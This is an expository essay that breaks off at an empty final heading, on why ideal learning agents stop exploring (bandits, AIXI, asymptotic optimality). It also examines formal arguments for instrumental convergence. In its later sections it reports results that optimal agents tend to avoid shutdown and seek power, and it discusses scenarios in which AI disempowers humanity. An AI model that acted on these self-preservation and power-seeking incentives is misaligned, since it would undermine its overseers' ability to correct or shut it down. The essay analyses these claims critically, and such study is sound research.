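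Weitzman's own version includes delays of one period for alpha and two for omega, with interest at 10% per period. By his formula, the delays lower the reservation values to about 56 and 58, so a company that already had a method saving 60 would develop neither technology. Without the delays, it would have developed omega and, if omega failed, alpha.

Under the rule, Pandora still stops even when the supply of boxes is unlimited. If she had endless independent boxes like omega, with no delays, she would open them until she found a prize of 240. On average, this would take five attempts and cost 100, leaving her with 140, which is the reservation value of each box. She would then leave the other boxes closed, because none could contain a better prize. Her search would have no such end if larger and larger prizes were always possible, or if she could keep every prize instead of only the best.

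Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on his simplifying assumptions. If the contents of one box are evidence about another, the best order can be very complicated. Pandora also has to open a box before she can take its prize, whereas the Go/Stay agent can go without testing. When the agent may take an option unexamined, a fixed ranking can fail. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between two uncertain options and one whose value is known. If the known option is poor, the agent should first examine the uncertain option with the wider spread of values, but if the known option is moderately good, it should first examine the other. (Researchers have since used box-opening tasks to study how language models search.)

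### Thinking as a purchase

An agent can have all the evidence it needs and still not know what to do, because working out what the evidence implies takes time. The ideal agent in Good's theorem doesn't have this problem, since it calculates instantly and without using any resources. For any real agent, a calculation is like a test in that it uses time and other resources, its result is uncertain beforehand, and the result may change the agent's choice.

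Good pursued this idea after he published the theorem. According to Hay and colleagues, he proposed in 1968 that a chess program could choose which lines of play to examine by how much each was expected to improve its move. They also report that James Matheson independently derived a similar idea from Howard's work on the value of information. Good later distinguished ordinary rationality from what he called type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

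Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general method for controlling computation. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs that computation and continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, an agent that follows this method stops computing and acts when no computation has a positive value.

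A chess program with only one legal move should play it immediately, because its choice is settled. There is also little reason to compare two moves at length if neither could turn out much better than the other.

Hay and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much an agent should deliberate in one simple case. The agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. A success is worth 1 unit. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, but each simulation subtracts c units. It should never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. If c is 0.01, the limit is 22 simulations, whatever their results.

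### The cost of deciding whether to learn

All these rules assume that the agent knows the net value of looking or thinking further. Working out that value also takes effort, so the agent seems to need another calculation to decide whether to work it out, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the regress problem. In his example, a person deciding how much to save for retirement could first deliberate about the amount, and before that about how to deliberate.

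The Go/Stay agent has the same difficulty. At a price of 3, it gains 17.1 units by looking ahead over all future tests and 13 by following the short-sighted rule. It should therefore spend at most 4.1 units on finding the better rule, but it can't know this limit without doing much of the work of finding that rule.

The philosopher Jon Elster answered that an agent should at some point stop deliberating and settle for an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that deciding what counts as good enough can itself require deliberation, so the regress continues. Other theorists try to define a final problem that contains every level of deliberation at once. Thorstad doubts that such problems are very relevant to those that limited agents face, because each new level is harder to solve than the last, and further levels soon add very little.

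Russell and Subramanian agree that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They suggest evaluating the agent's whole program instead of each separate act of deliberation. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well in its environment as any program its hardware could run. Such a program might contain the rule "test until one result leads by two" and follow it without checking each time whether it is worth following. This seems the best answer for artificial agents, because a designer can work out a rule once and the agent can use it many times. But the designer still has to do the work of finding the rule, and a rule that does well on the whole will sometimes lead the agent to run a test it doesn't need or skip one it does.

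Counting the cost of deciding whether to run a test can make an agent gather more or less information than it otherwise would. If a test costs 0.1 units and working out whether to run it costs 1, the agent may do best to run it every time without asking whether it is worthwhile, and so collect many results it never uses. If the price of the test rose to 20, the same agent might do best to ignore tests of that kind. Because its habit of testing depends on the low price, the habit alone is poor evidence of a drive to acquire knowledge.

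## Why ideal learning agents stop exploring

The Go/Stay agent runs its tests first and then makes a single choice. Many agents have no separate tests. They choose repeatedly and can learn an option's reward only by taking it. To get that information, they give up the reward that a better-looking option would have given them.

The standard model of this situation is the bandit problem. In each round, the agent picks one of several options without knowing their average payoffs, then sees only that option's payoff. The agent explores when it picks an option for what it may learn, and exploits when it picks the option that looks best on its current evidence.

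### Giving up on the better option

Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 units in every round. A new option pays either 1 or 0, and it pays 1 in 80% of rounds if it is good and in 20% if it is bad. The agent thinks good and bad are equally likely. Its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that it multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each round of delay. The agent is Bayes-optimal, so it maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs and takes into account what it will learn on the way.

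Each trial of the new option works like the 80% test, so it shifts the agent's odds by the same factor of 4. At the start, both options have an expected payoff of 0.5 for the next round. The agent tries the new one because it might learn something useful at no expected loss.

If the first trial fails, the agent's credence that the new option is good drops to 0.2. The next trial would yield 0.32 on average, which is 0.18 less than the familiar option. But a success would raise the credence back to 0.5 with many rounds still to come, and when that possibility is included, trying again adds about 0.11 units.

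If the second trial fails too, the credence drops to 1/17, and the agent would expect to lose about 0.265 units in that round by trying again. A good option would bring it an extra 0.3 units in every later round, worth 2.7 units after discounting. So even if one more trial showed for certain whether the option is good, the agent would expect to gain only 2.7/17, or about 0.16 units, and it goes back to the familiar option. It then sees no more of the new option's payoffs, so its credence stays at 1/17 and it never has a reason to try again.

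There is a 1/16 chance that a good option's failures will at some point outnumber its successes by two. One agent in 16 will therefore abandon a good option forever, despite having chosen optimally given what it had seen.

Good's theorem still holds here. If the agent could find out for free whether the new option was good, the answer would be worth 3/17, or about 0.18 units, and the agent would accept it. A run of successes with the new option would also change the agent's choice. The agent stops exploring because it would have to give up more expected reward to get the only available information than that information is worth.

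Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the bandit problem to a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe his question as whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to learn everything about demand eventually. Rothschild showed that, in general, the seller is not. His seller chose from a finite list of prices, but later economists found that learning can also remain incomplete when the seller is free to choose any price.

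In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller can fail to learn which of two demand formulas is right. At a price p between 0.5 and 1.5, a customer buys with probability either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give a probability of one half at a price of 1, so whether a customer buys at that price is no evidence for either. Suppose the seller thinks the second formula is twice as likely as the first. The weighted average of the two is then 1 − 0.5p, and the expected revenue, p × (1 − 0.5p), is highest at p = 1. If the seller considers only the next customer, it will charge 1, learn nothing, and keep charging 1 forever. It will earn an average of 0.5 per customer, although the best price would earn about 0.544 under the first formula or 0.533 under the second.

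That seller is short-sighted, but a far-sighted one can also stop learning. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that, for some pairs of demand curves, prices can settle at the uninformative price even when the seller takes the whole discounted future into account.

Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, call it well known that an agent that discounts the future and chooses among independent options always has some chance of settling on a worse one. "Always" is a little too strong, because there is no such chance if one trial completely reveals an option's payoff and is worth making. In their own model, an agent chooses a set of tools in each period. They prove that its beliefs eventually settle, though not necessarily on the truth, and that from some point on it chooses only sets that look best given those beliefs. In their simulations, popular methods designed to eventually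 find the truth can do comparatively badly when future rewards are discounted.

A sequence of agents can fail in the same way. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), each new agent inherits its predecessors' data, controls a fixed number of rounds, and explores optimally within them. For any fixed episode length, learning still fails with positive probability in essentially every instance of the problem. Each agent can explore for its own benefit, but has no reason to give up reward for knowledge that only its successors would use.

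### AIXI and the late button

The agents so far consider only a few possibilities. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Its prior assigns each one some probability, with more for those that have shorter programs. AIXI then takes the actions that maximise its expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learning agent.

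AIXI initially rules out no computable environment, and Hutter conjectured that in any such environment it would, on average, come to act as well as possible. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class of environments. They find this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way. The bandit example suggests that they do, and that this balance leads them to stop exploring.

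*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that can be pictured as a choice between two buttons. The steady button gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The late button either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the late button giving 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is again 0.9.

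It helps to measure values as averages over all future steps, weighted by the discounting, so that pressing the steady button for ever is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent presses the late button at step 0 and goes back to the steady one for good if it gets nothing. This plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than 0.5, so an agent that never explored would be making a mistake.

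Later tests are harder to justify. If a test succeeds, the agent gets 1 instead of 0.5 from then on, a gain of 0.5. If it fails, the agent loses the payoff from one step, which carries a tenth of the total weight, so the loss is 0.05. A last test is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 1/11. After a failure at step k, the probability that the late button will ever produce a payoff is 1/(k + 3). After a failure at step 100, for instance, it is 1/103, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that any plan with a further test is worth at most about 0.455 from that test on. A failure at step 8 or later is enough to end all testing.

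They leave the best schedule of tests unsolved, but working backwards gives it. The agent should press the late button at steps 1, 7 and 106, and never again if it gets nothing all three times. The wait after step 7 is long because the button then has only a 1/10 chance of ever giving a reward, barely above the 1/11 the agent needs, and this chance is spread over all later steps. The agent has to wait until the steps that have passed account for nearly all of it.

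If the late button starts to give reward at step 107 or later, the agent will never observe the change and will forever receive half the reward it could have had. The agent assigned this possibility a probability of 1/216 from the beginning.

### A prior that forbids exploring

AIXI may not even begin to explore. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to any chosen routine that a computer could carry out, such as pressing the same button at every step.

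The construction adds one special environment to the usual mixture. While the agent keeps to the routine, this environment behaves exactly as the usual mixture would predict. Once the agent departs from the routine, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. Suppose the agent assigns this environment a probability of about 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over all computable environments as before. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward from departing is at most about 0.01 per step, even if every other environment then gave the maximum reward. The agent therefore keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

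The special environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions about the routine, so nothing the agent sees while following it counts against the threat, and its credence in the threat stays at 0.99. Only departing from the routine could refute the threat, and the agent believes it has an excellent reason not to depart. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not the results of other actions.

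Although nobody would choose the dogmatic prior for a useful agent, it satisfies the formal requirement on AIXI's prior, which is to give some probability to every computable environment. The construction also works for any computable routine, including one of endless experiments, which AIXI would carry out because it would expect a bad outcome if it stopped. So Bayes-optimality and a prior that covers every computable environment don't determine how much an agent will explore. That also depends on how much probability the agent gives to each environment, especially those where exploring does lasting harm.

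### Acting well in the long run

Some theorists want a stronger guarantee than Bayes-optimality gives, and Lattimore and Hutter define two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value possible from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero.

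The guarantee has to hold in every environment, however improbable. An agent with this guarantee can't give up on the late button after step 106, because the button starts giving reward at step 107 in one of the environments it has to allow for, and at step one million in another. It therefore has to keep pressing the button from time to time forever. The Bayes-optimal agent weighs each of these environments by its probability and stops testing because, by its own beliefs, the total expected gain is smaller than what it would lose by testing.

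Even this much exploration may not be enough for the strong version. In a proof by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent chooses between Up, which gives a reward of 0.5, and Down, which gives 0. To act optimally, it must eventually stop choosing Down for long runs. But in another environment, which looks the same until then, a long enough run of Down after that point leads to a reward of 1 forever, and the agent never finds it. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that, for any computable way of discounting, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

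The proof assumes that the agent's history fully determines its actions. An agent that sometimes explores at random can avoid the proof's conclusion by letting the probability of a long run of Down approach zero without ever reaching it. Cohen and colleagues cite a later agent, Inq, which explores at random and is strongly asymptotically optimal for the usual kind of discounting.

Both versions define optimality relative to the agent's current situation, however it got there. An agent that has walked into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, since no action there would be better.

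### How exploration destroys the explorer

In the bandit problem and the example of the buttons, the agent loses one round's payoff when an experiment fails, but in the real world an experiment can destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become inaccessible to it.

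The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try, again and again, every course of action that it keeps having the chance to try. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to jump off a roof but does so only nine times. There is a computable environment that matches the real one exactly until the tenth jump and then gives the greatest possible reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience rules out this environment, and the agent must do well in it too, so it has to jump a tenth time. The same argument applies after any number of jumps.

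The second step is that if each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all falls to zero as the attempts continue. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. It can survive for ever only if the opportunities run out, so that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which it could cause its own destruction with more than a negligible probability. The paper calls such an agent incapacitated. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it covers only opportunities that recur regularly.

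The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If there were one, an agent could reach it and stop exploring. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents would be destroyed even without this assumption. The theorem does not specify when an agent will be destroyed, so it does not show that destruction is likely within any given period.

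"Incapacitated" is also a strong word. The paper grants that a chess program can't destroy itself, yet nobody calls it incapacitated. But it argues that an advanced agent acting in the world would lose many other abilities if it lost every way to bring about its own destruction, since even a pen can be used to do fatal harm. This seems right for an agent that has to deal with people and machinery, but is less obvious for one that could build itself a very safe place to work.

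The result depends mainly on the assumption that the agent must do well in every computable environment, however absurd. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to. It can judge that a tenth jump is very unlikely to lead to paradise and very likely to break its legs. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too great. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

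Mentee, a proposed learning agent, never explores on its own. Instead, it sometimes hands control to a mentor, who might be a human, and observes the result. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to do this. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. The probability that it hands over control also falls to zero, so even an agent built to learn gradually stops seeking new information.

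### Making information a goal

If reward alone produces too little exploration, a designer can make information part of the goal. Orseau and his colleagues designed knowledge-seeking agents, for which information is the only goal. In one version, the agent chooses the actions it expects to change its beliefs about the environment most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It cannot predict which way its beliefs will move, or it would have moved them already, but it can predict that some experiments will move them further than others. These agents explore very thoroughly, and in the long run they learn to predict their environment perfectly. They value information about the late button even if they will never want the money.

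BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed, combines the two aims. It normally maximises expected reward, but whenever it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount, it explores for a while as a knowledge-seeking agent would. The threshold falls over time and the bursts of exploration grow longer. Cohen and colleagues explain that the bursts nevertheless become rarer if the agent's prior has finite entropy, because learning the whole truth would then provide only a finite number of bits on average. Inq relies on the same fact. In the bandit example, the total is one bit, because the new option is equally likely to be good or bad.

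Thompson sampling keeps an agent exploring without any explicit reward for information. The agent picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its credence in it, then acts for a time as if that hypothesis were true. An agent with a credence of 1/17 that the new option is better would try it about one time in 17. Thompson sampling achieves weak asymptotic optimality in general computable environments.

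Practical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, often uses a simpler method, the curiosity bonus. The designer adds a small reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, or for observations that the program predicted badly. In the bandit example, an agent that has just seen two failures would lose about 0.24 units by trying the new option once more, after allowing for what it might learn. A one-off bonus of 0.25 would therefore be enough to make it try the option again.

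A bonus for surprise can attract a program to things that are merely unpredictable. Random static on a screen never becomes predictable, so a program that receives a reward for each prediction error may keep watching it. An agent that seeks changes in its beliefs about the environment has no reason to keep watching once it knows the screen is random, because more static would not change those beliefs.

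These agents may well have a drive to acquire knowledge, but it comes from the bonus or schedule that their designers added. Designers add these because an agent that values information only as a means often seeks too little of it for the designers' purposes.

### When the ideal agent does learn enough

A Bayes-optimal agent can learn nearly everything it needs without an exploration bonus, but only if it is very patient and its mistakes are not permanent.

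Francetich and Kreps consider an agent that chooses tools and has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Under one simple rule, the agent takes every tool at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which lets it observe everything, and takes the set that looks best at all other steps. It explores in only 10 of the first 1,000 steps and 20 of the first million, yet it is certain to identify the true hypothesis in the end. Its average payoff approaches what it would have received had it known the truth from the start. As the discount factor approaches 1, the early losses matter less, and the value of following the rule approaches the value of full knowledge.

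An agent's shortfall under a hypothesis is the difference between the best possible payoff and its own. The Bayes-optimal agent does not follow this rule, but it minimizes the prior-weighted average of these shortfalls, so its average is no larger than the rule's. Since the rule's average shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, the Bayes-optimal agent's must too. Shortfalls can't be negative and therefore can't offset one another, so the agent's shortfall shrinks to zero under every hypothesis to which its prior gives positive probability.

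Raising the discount factor in the earlier example to 0.99 makes the agent give up on the new option only when failures outnumber successes by three, which lowers its chance of abandoning a good option from 1/16 to 1/64. At 0.999, it gives up only when failures outnumber successes by five, and the chance falls to 1/1,024. The chance never reaches zero as long as the agent discounts the future at all.

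The argument extends beyond bandits to ergodic environments, where the agent can always get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity. In ergodic environments with finitely many states, known learning rules achieve an average reward that approaches the best possible. A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers only such environments must eventually do as well if its horizon grows without limit.

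Whether an agent explores depends on its prior as well as its environment. An agent with a dogmatic prior may refuse to explore a perfectly safe world because it assigns high probability to a trap that isn't there. Leike and Hutter conclude that, without further assumptions about AIXI's prior, we can't say that it will succeed even in all ergodic environments or all bandit problems.

A growing horizon doesn't help in every kind of environment, either. With a discount factor of 0.9, about 90% of the weight always falls on the next 22 steps, but other discount functions make the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for one such function, no agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. An agent of age t may have to explore for about t more steps to find the payoffs that matter to it. If it kept checking for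 such payoffs, it would spend so much of its life exploring that it could not act well on average in environments without them.

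## What proofs of instrumental convergence show about information

AIXI and the bandit agents each maximise a known reward. The claim about AI systems covers agents with almost any goal, so a proof of it must apply to agents whose goals are unknown. Several researchers have offered such proofs, but most of the proofs concern power and cover information only as one way of having power.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled assignments as the second. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so avoiding shutdown is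 optimal for most assignments if the agent maximises its average reward. For one small example, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the minimum proportion from half to three-quarters. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead divide a universe into regions that change depending on what the agent does. MIRI, the institute where both men worked, explains in *New paper* (2015) that powerful agents in this model have incentives to reshape the regions where humans live, unless the agents' utility functions place value on the state of those regions.

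The theorems of Turner and colleagues can't show that agents gather information, because the agent in them has nothing left to investigate. It always sees which state it is in, and its policy is optimal for the true rules by which one state leads to another. Turner and colleagues leave partially observable environments to future work.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general framework that can represent information. An agent moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice it might reach. Following a strategy gives each outcome a probability, and this list of probabilities is a lottery. Each position in the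 tree therefore offers the agent a set of lotteries.

The agent maximises expected utility, but its utilities are random. Tarsney makes only three assumptions about their probability distribution. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability, so no outcome has an advantage from the start. Every range of possible utilities has some chance of occurring. The agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes, because then it would have no goals.

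Suppose this agent must choose between two positions, and some scale ranks one of them higher. The scale is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney's agent breaks ties at random, so it would satisfy weak convergence even if it never cared which position it got.

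In the simplest sense of power, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, because the extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, and for any extra lottery there are utilities that make it better than everything in the smaller set. But it is not absolutely convergent, because some agents' favourite lottery is already in the smaller set.

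Absolute convergence requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent with any preferences among outcomes can then do better by moving some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

Often neither set contains the other, because the two positions lead to different outcomes. Tarsney therefore also compares the sets after relabelling the outcomes. He can prove weak convergence if the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and strict convergence if it also extends beyond that copy in every direction.

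### Why free information never shrinks the set

As in Good's proof, an agent that accepts free information can still do what it would have done without it. It therefore keeps every lottery it could have had by declining, and it may gain new ones because it can now act differently after different results.

Tarsney concludes that his first two results "subsume the claim that information acquisition is a convergent instrumental goal". He also counts better reasoning about old evidence as acquiring information. But the strength of the convergence depends on what the information adds to an agent's set of options. Irrelevant information adds nothing, so each agent in his model is equally likely to take or decline it.

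For information that does add something, imagine two unmarked doors. One leads to outcome 1 and the other to outcome 2, and the agent thinks both arrangements equally likely. If it opens a door without knowing which is which, it gets each outcome with probability 1/2. If it finds out first, it can give outcome 1 any probability from 0 to 1. Every agent that prefers one outcome to the other gains from this, so convergence is absolute. (Tarsney assumes at least three outcomes, but this part of his argument also works with two.)

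The agent may also have a glass door, through which it can see outcome 3. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so a third of agents will like outcome 3 best. They will open the glass door whatever they learn about the other two, so the information is worth nothing to them. The remaining two-thirds gain something from it. If the agents with nothing to gain decide by coin toss whether to take the free information, 5/6 of all agents take it, so convergence is strict but not absolute.

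An agent that knows what is behind the unmarked doors can bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty, which is the most power an agent could have over them. Yet a third of agents would gain nothing from this power.

### What random agents will pay

An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will give up something to reach it. Tarsney considers an agent that can reach such a position only by accepting some risk of a bad outcome. If the more powerful position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, every agent that has any preferences will accept a small enough risk. If it only adds some lotteries, some agents will accept a small risk and others won't accept any.

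How small the risk must be depends on the agent's utilities, which the three assumptions don't determine. Tarsney says exact calculations would be possible if, for example, each utility were drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, but leaves them for later research.

The two unmarked doors make an easy case. Call the utilities of the two outcomes u₁ and u₂. Without information, the agent expects (u₁ + u₂)/2. With it, the agent gets whichever is larger. Perfect information is therefore worth

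|u₁ − u₂|/2

An agent buys the information at price c if its two utilities, u₁ and u₂, differ by more than 2c. On a unit square with u₁ and u₂ as its axes, the agents that buy fill two opposite corners. Each corner is a right triangle with legs of length 1 − 2c, so their total area is (1 − 2c)². The glass door further lowers the share of agents that buy.

| Price of the information | Share that buys, two unmarked doors | Share that buys, glass door added |
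|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 67% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With two doors, the information is worth 1/6 on average and never more than 1/2. Every agent with a preference would take it for free, but at any price above about 0.15, most would choose a door without it. So even under absolute convergence, the strongest grade, most agents may refuse to pay a moderate price for information.

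If acquiring the information instead carries a risk of ending up with an outcome worth 0, agents are somewhat more willing to acquire it. A share of 1 − 2p would accept a risk of p, so 80% of agents would accept a 10% risk and 20% would accept a 40% risk.

These figures depend on every agent disliking the price by the same amount, which Tarsney's framework doesn't assume. Suppose the price is money, and the outcomes include whether the agent still has it. There are then four outcomes, since the agent can get either of the original two with or without its money. If all four utilities are random, an agent is as likely to prefer being poorer as being richer. In that case 17/24 of agents, or about 71%, would pay, whatever the amount. (The theorem about relabelled sets guarantees only that at least half would.) Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals also doesn't know what it would dislike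 giving up.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar point about superintelligent agents. People have suggested to him that such agents would acquire resources and cognitive enhancement because doing so would have few downsides for them. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right, and for the same reason, nobody can show that random agents will refuse to make sacrifices for knowledge without first assuming that they value what they would have to give up.

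### Whether the idealisation matters

Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Each option closes off something that another leaves open, so one set of lotteries will rarely, if ever, contain another. He argues that idealised results can still be informative. His examples are Good's theorem, which applies to free information even though information is almost never literally free, and results about infinitely repeated games, even though no real game goes on forever.

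The two-door example supports him when information is cheap, since about 96% of agents still buy it at a price of 0.01. The idealised result also gives the correct direction of a small incentive.

With the glass door, however, even the smallest price lowers the share of agents that acquire the information from 5/6 to about 2/3. Agents that like outcome 3 best no longer toss a coin, because paying for useless information is worse than not paying. This case is a counterexample to Tarsney's claim that an agent's probability of choosing a position varies continuously with the lotteries on offer, because so many agents are exactly indifferent when the information is free. The idealised result also doesn't distinguish an agent that would pay 0.01 from one that would pay 0.4, so it gives no guidance about substantial prices, which are the ones that matter for a drive to acquire knowledge.

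### Being useful and being worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments for convergence often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that having certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them to such an extent that success would permanently disempower humanity.

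Thorstad argues that an agent has many goals at once, and that getting something that serves several of them may damage others. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Tarsney's result about information is mainly a case of Goal Realization. It also supports a small part of Goal Pursuit, because agents tend to favor free information. The claim that agents have a drive to acquire knowledge is a quantitative version of Goal Pursuit, since it concerns how much agents pursue knowledge. It doesn't amount to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an agent could spend heavily on research without disempowering anyone.

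Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. He also imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If Sia stops to improve its own thinking, the milk arrives later.

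Gallow then asks what can be predicted about Sia if its desires are random. In a one-off choice between two acts, nothing can be predicted, because Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. If the desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that might lead to many different results is an average over all of them, so such an act is seldom the best or worst available. The effect can be modest, as in Gallow's illustration, where the three acts have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

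When Sia makes a series of choices, it also tends to favour acts that leave it with more choices later. For example, suppose that each day, for many days, it can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one the next day. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be the best. In many simple cases, it will also avoid changing its own desires.

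Gallow finds no such bias towards cognitive enhancement. He suspects enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what it will choose once it thinks better. Enhancement would also give Sia more choices. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which of two such opposing biases would be stronger in a particular decision.

His doubt about enhancement doesn't apply straightforwardly to information. An agent that plans to find out what is behind the unmarked doors can't predict which door it will open, but it can be sure which outcome it will get. Whether this leaves more or less to chance depends on whether Sia cares only about the outcome or also about how it gets there.

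He also describes a case in which Sia, which wants only paperclips, gives some up to avoid free information. Yesterday a predictor that is never wrong gave Sia 100 paperclips if Sia was going to hand one back today, and otherwise gave it none. Sia will learn what the predictor did unless it now gives up 90 paperclips. If it learns this, it has no reason to hand one back, since that would only lose it a paperclip. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing.

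Suppose Sia pays to stay ignorant. According to evidential decision theory, it should do whatever it would be most glad to learn it had done. It will then hand a paperclip back, because this is evidence that it received 100. It ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, which is more than nothing, so it pays. Some philosophers think that Sia should instead resolve to hand the paperclip back whatever it learns, and so keep 99. The case can't arise in Tarsney's trees, where the probabilities at each chance event don't depend on what the agent will do later.

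Gallow adds that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will choose either.

### Random goals and actual agents

Even a strong tendency among random agents may be weak evidence about the agents that people build. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping his utilities for the two outcomes would make him prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had that preference. If blackmail and murder are also options, most ways of shuffling his utilities favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

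He directs this objection at Turner and colleagues, but it applies equally to the shares in the table. Those shares describe a population of agents with uniformly random utilities, which no developer is trying to produce. Tarsney acknowledges this and doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

Thorstad also objects that results of this kind depend on how one counts states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. There it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled rewards favour going there. So either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether a sophisticated agent will go there.

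The same thing happens with the doors. Ten glass doors could replace the one glass door and lead to ten rooms that differ only in their wallpaper. If each room then counts as a separate outcome with its own random utility, the share of agents with any use for the information falls from two-thirds to one-sixth. Few real agents would care about the wallpaper that much. A prediction about how many agents want information therefore needs both a distribution of goals and a reason for dividing up the outcomes one way rather than another.

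### Agents close to absolute power

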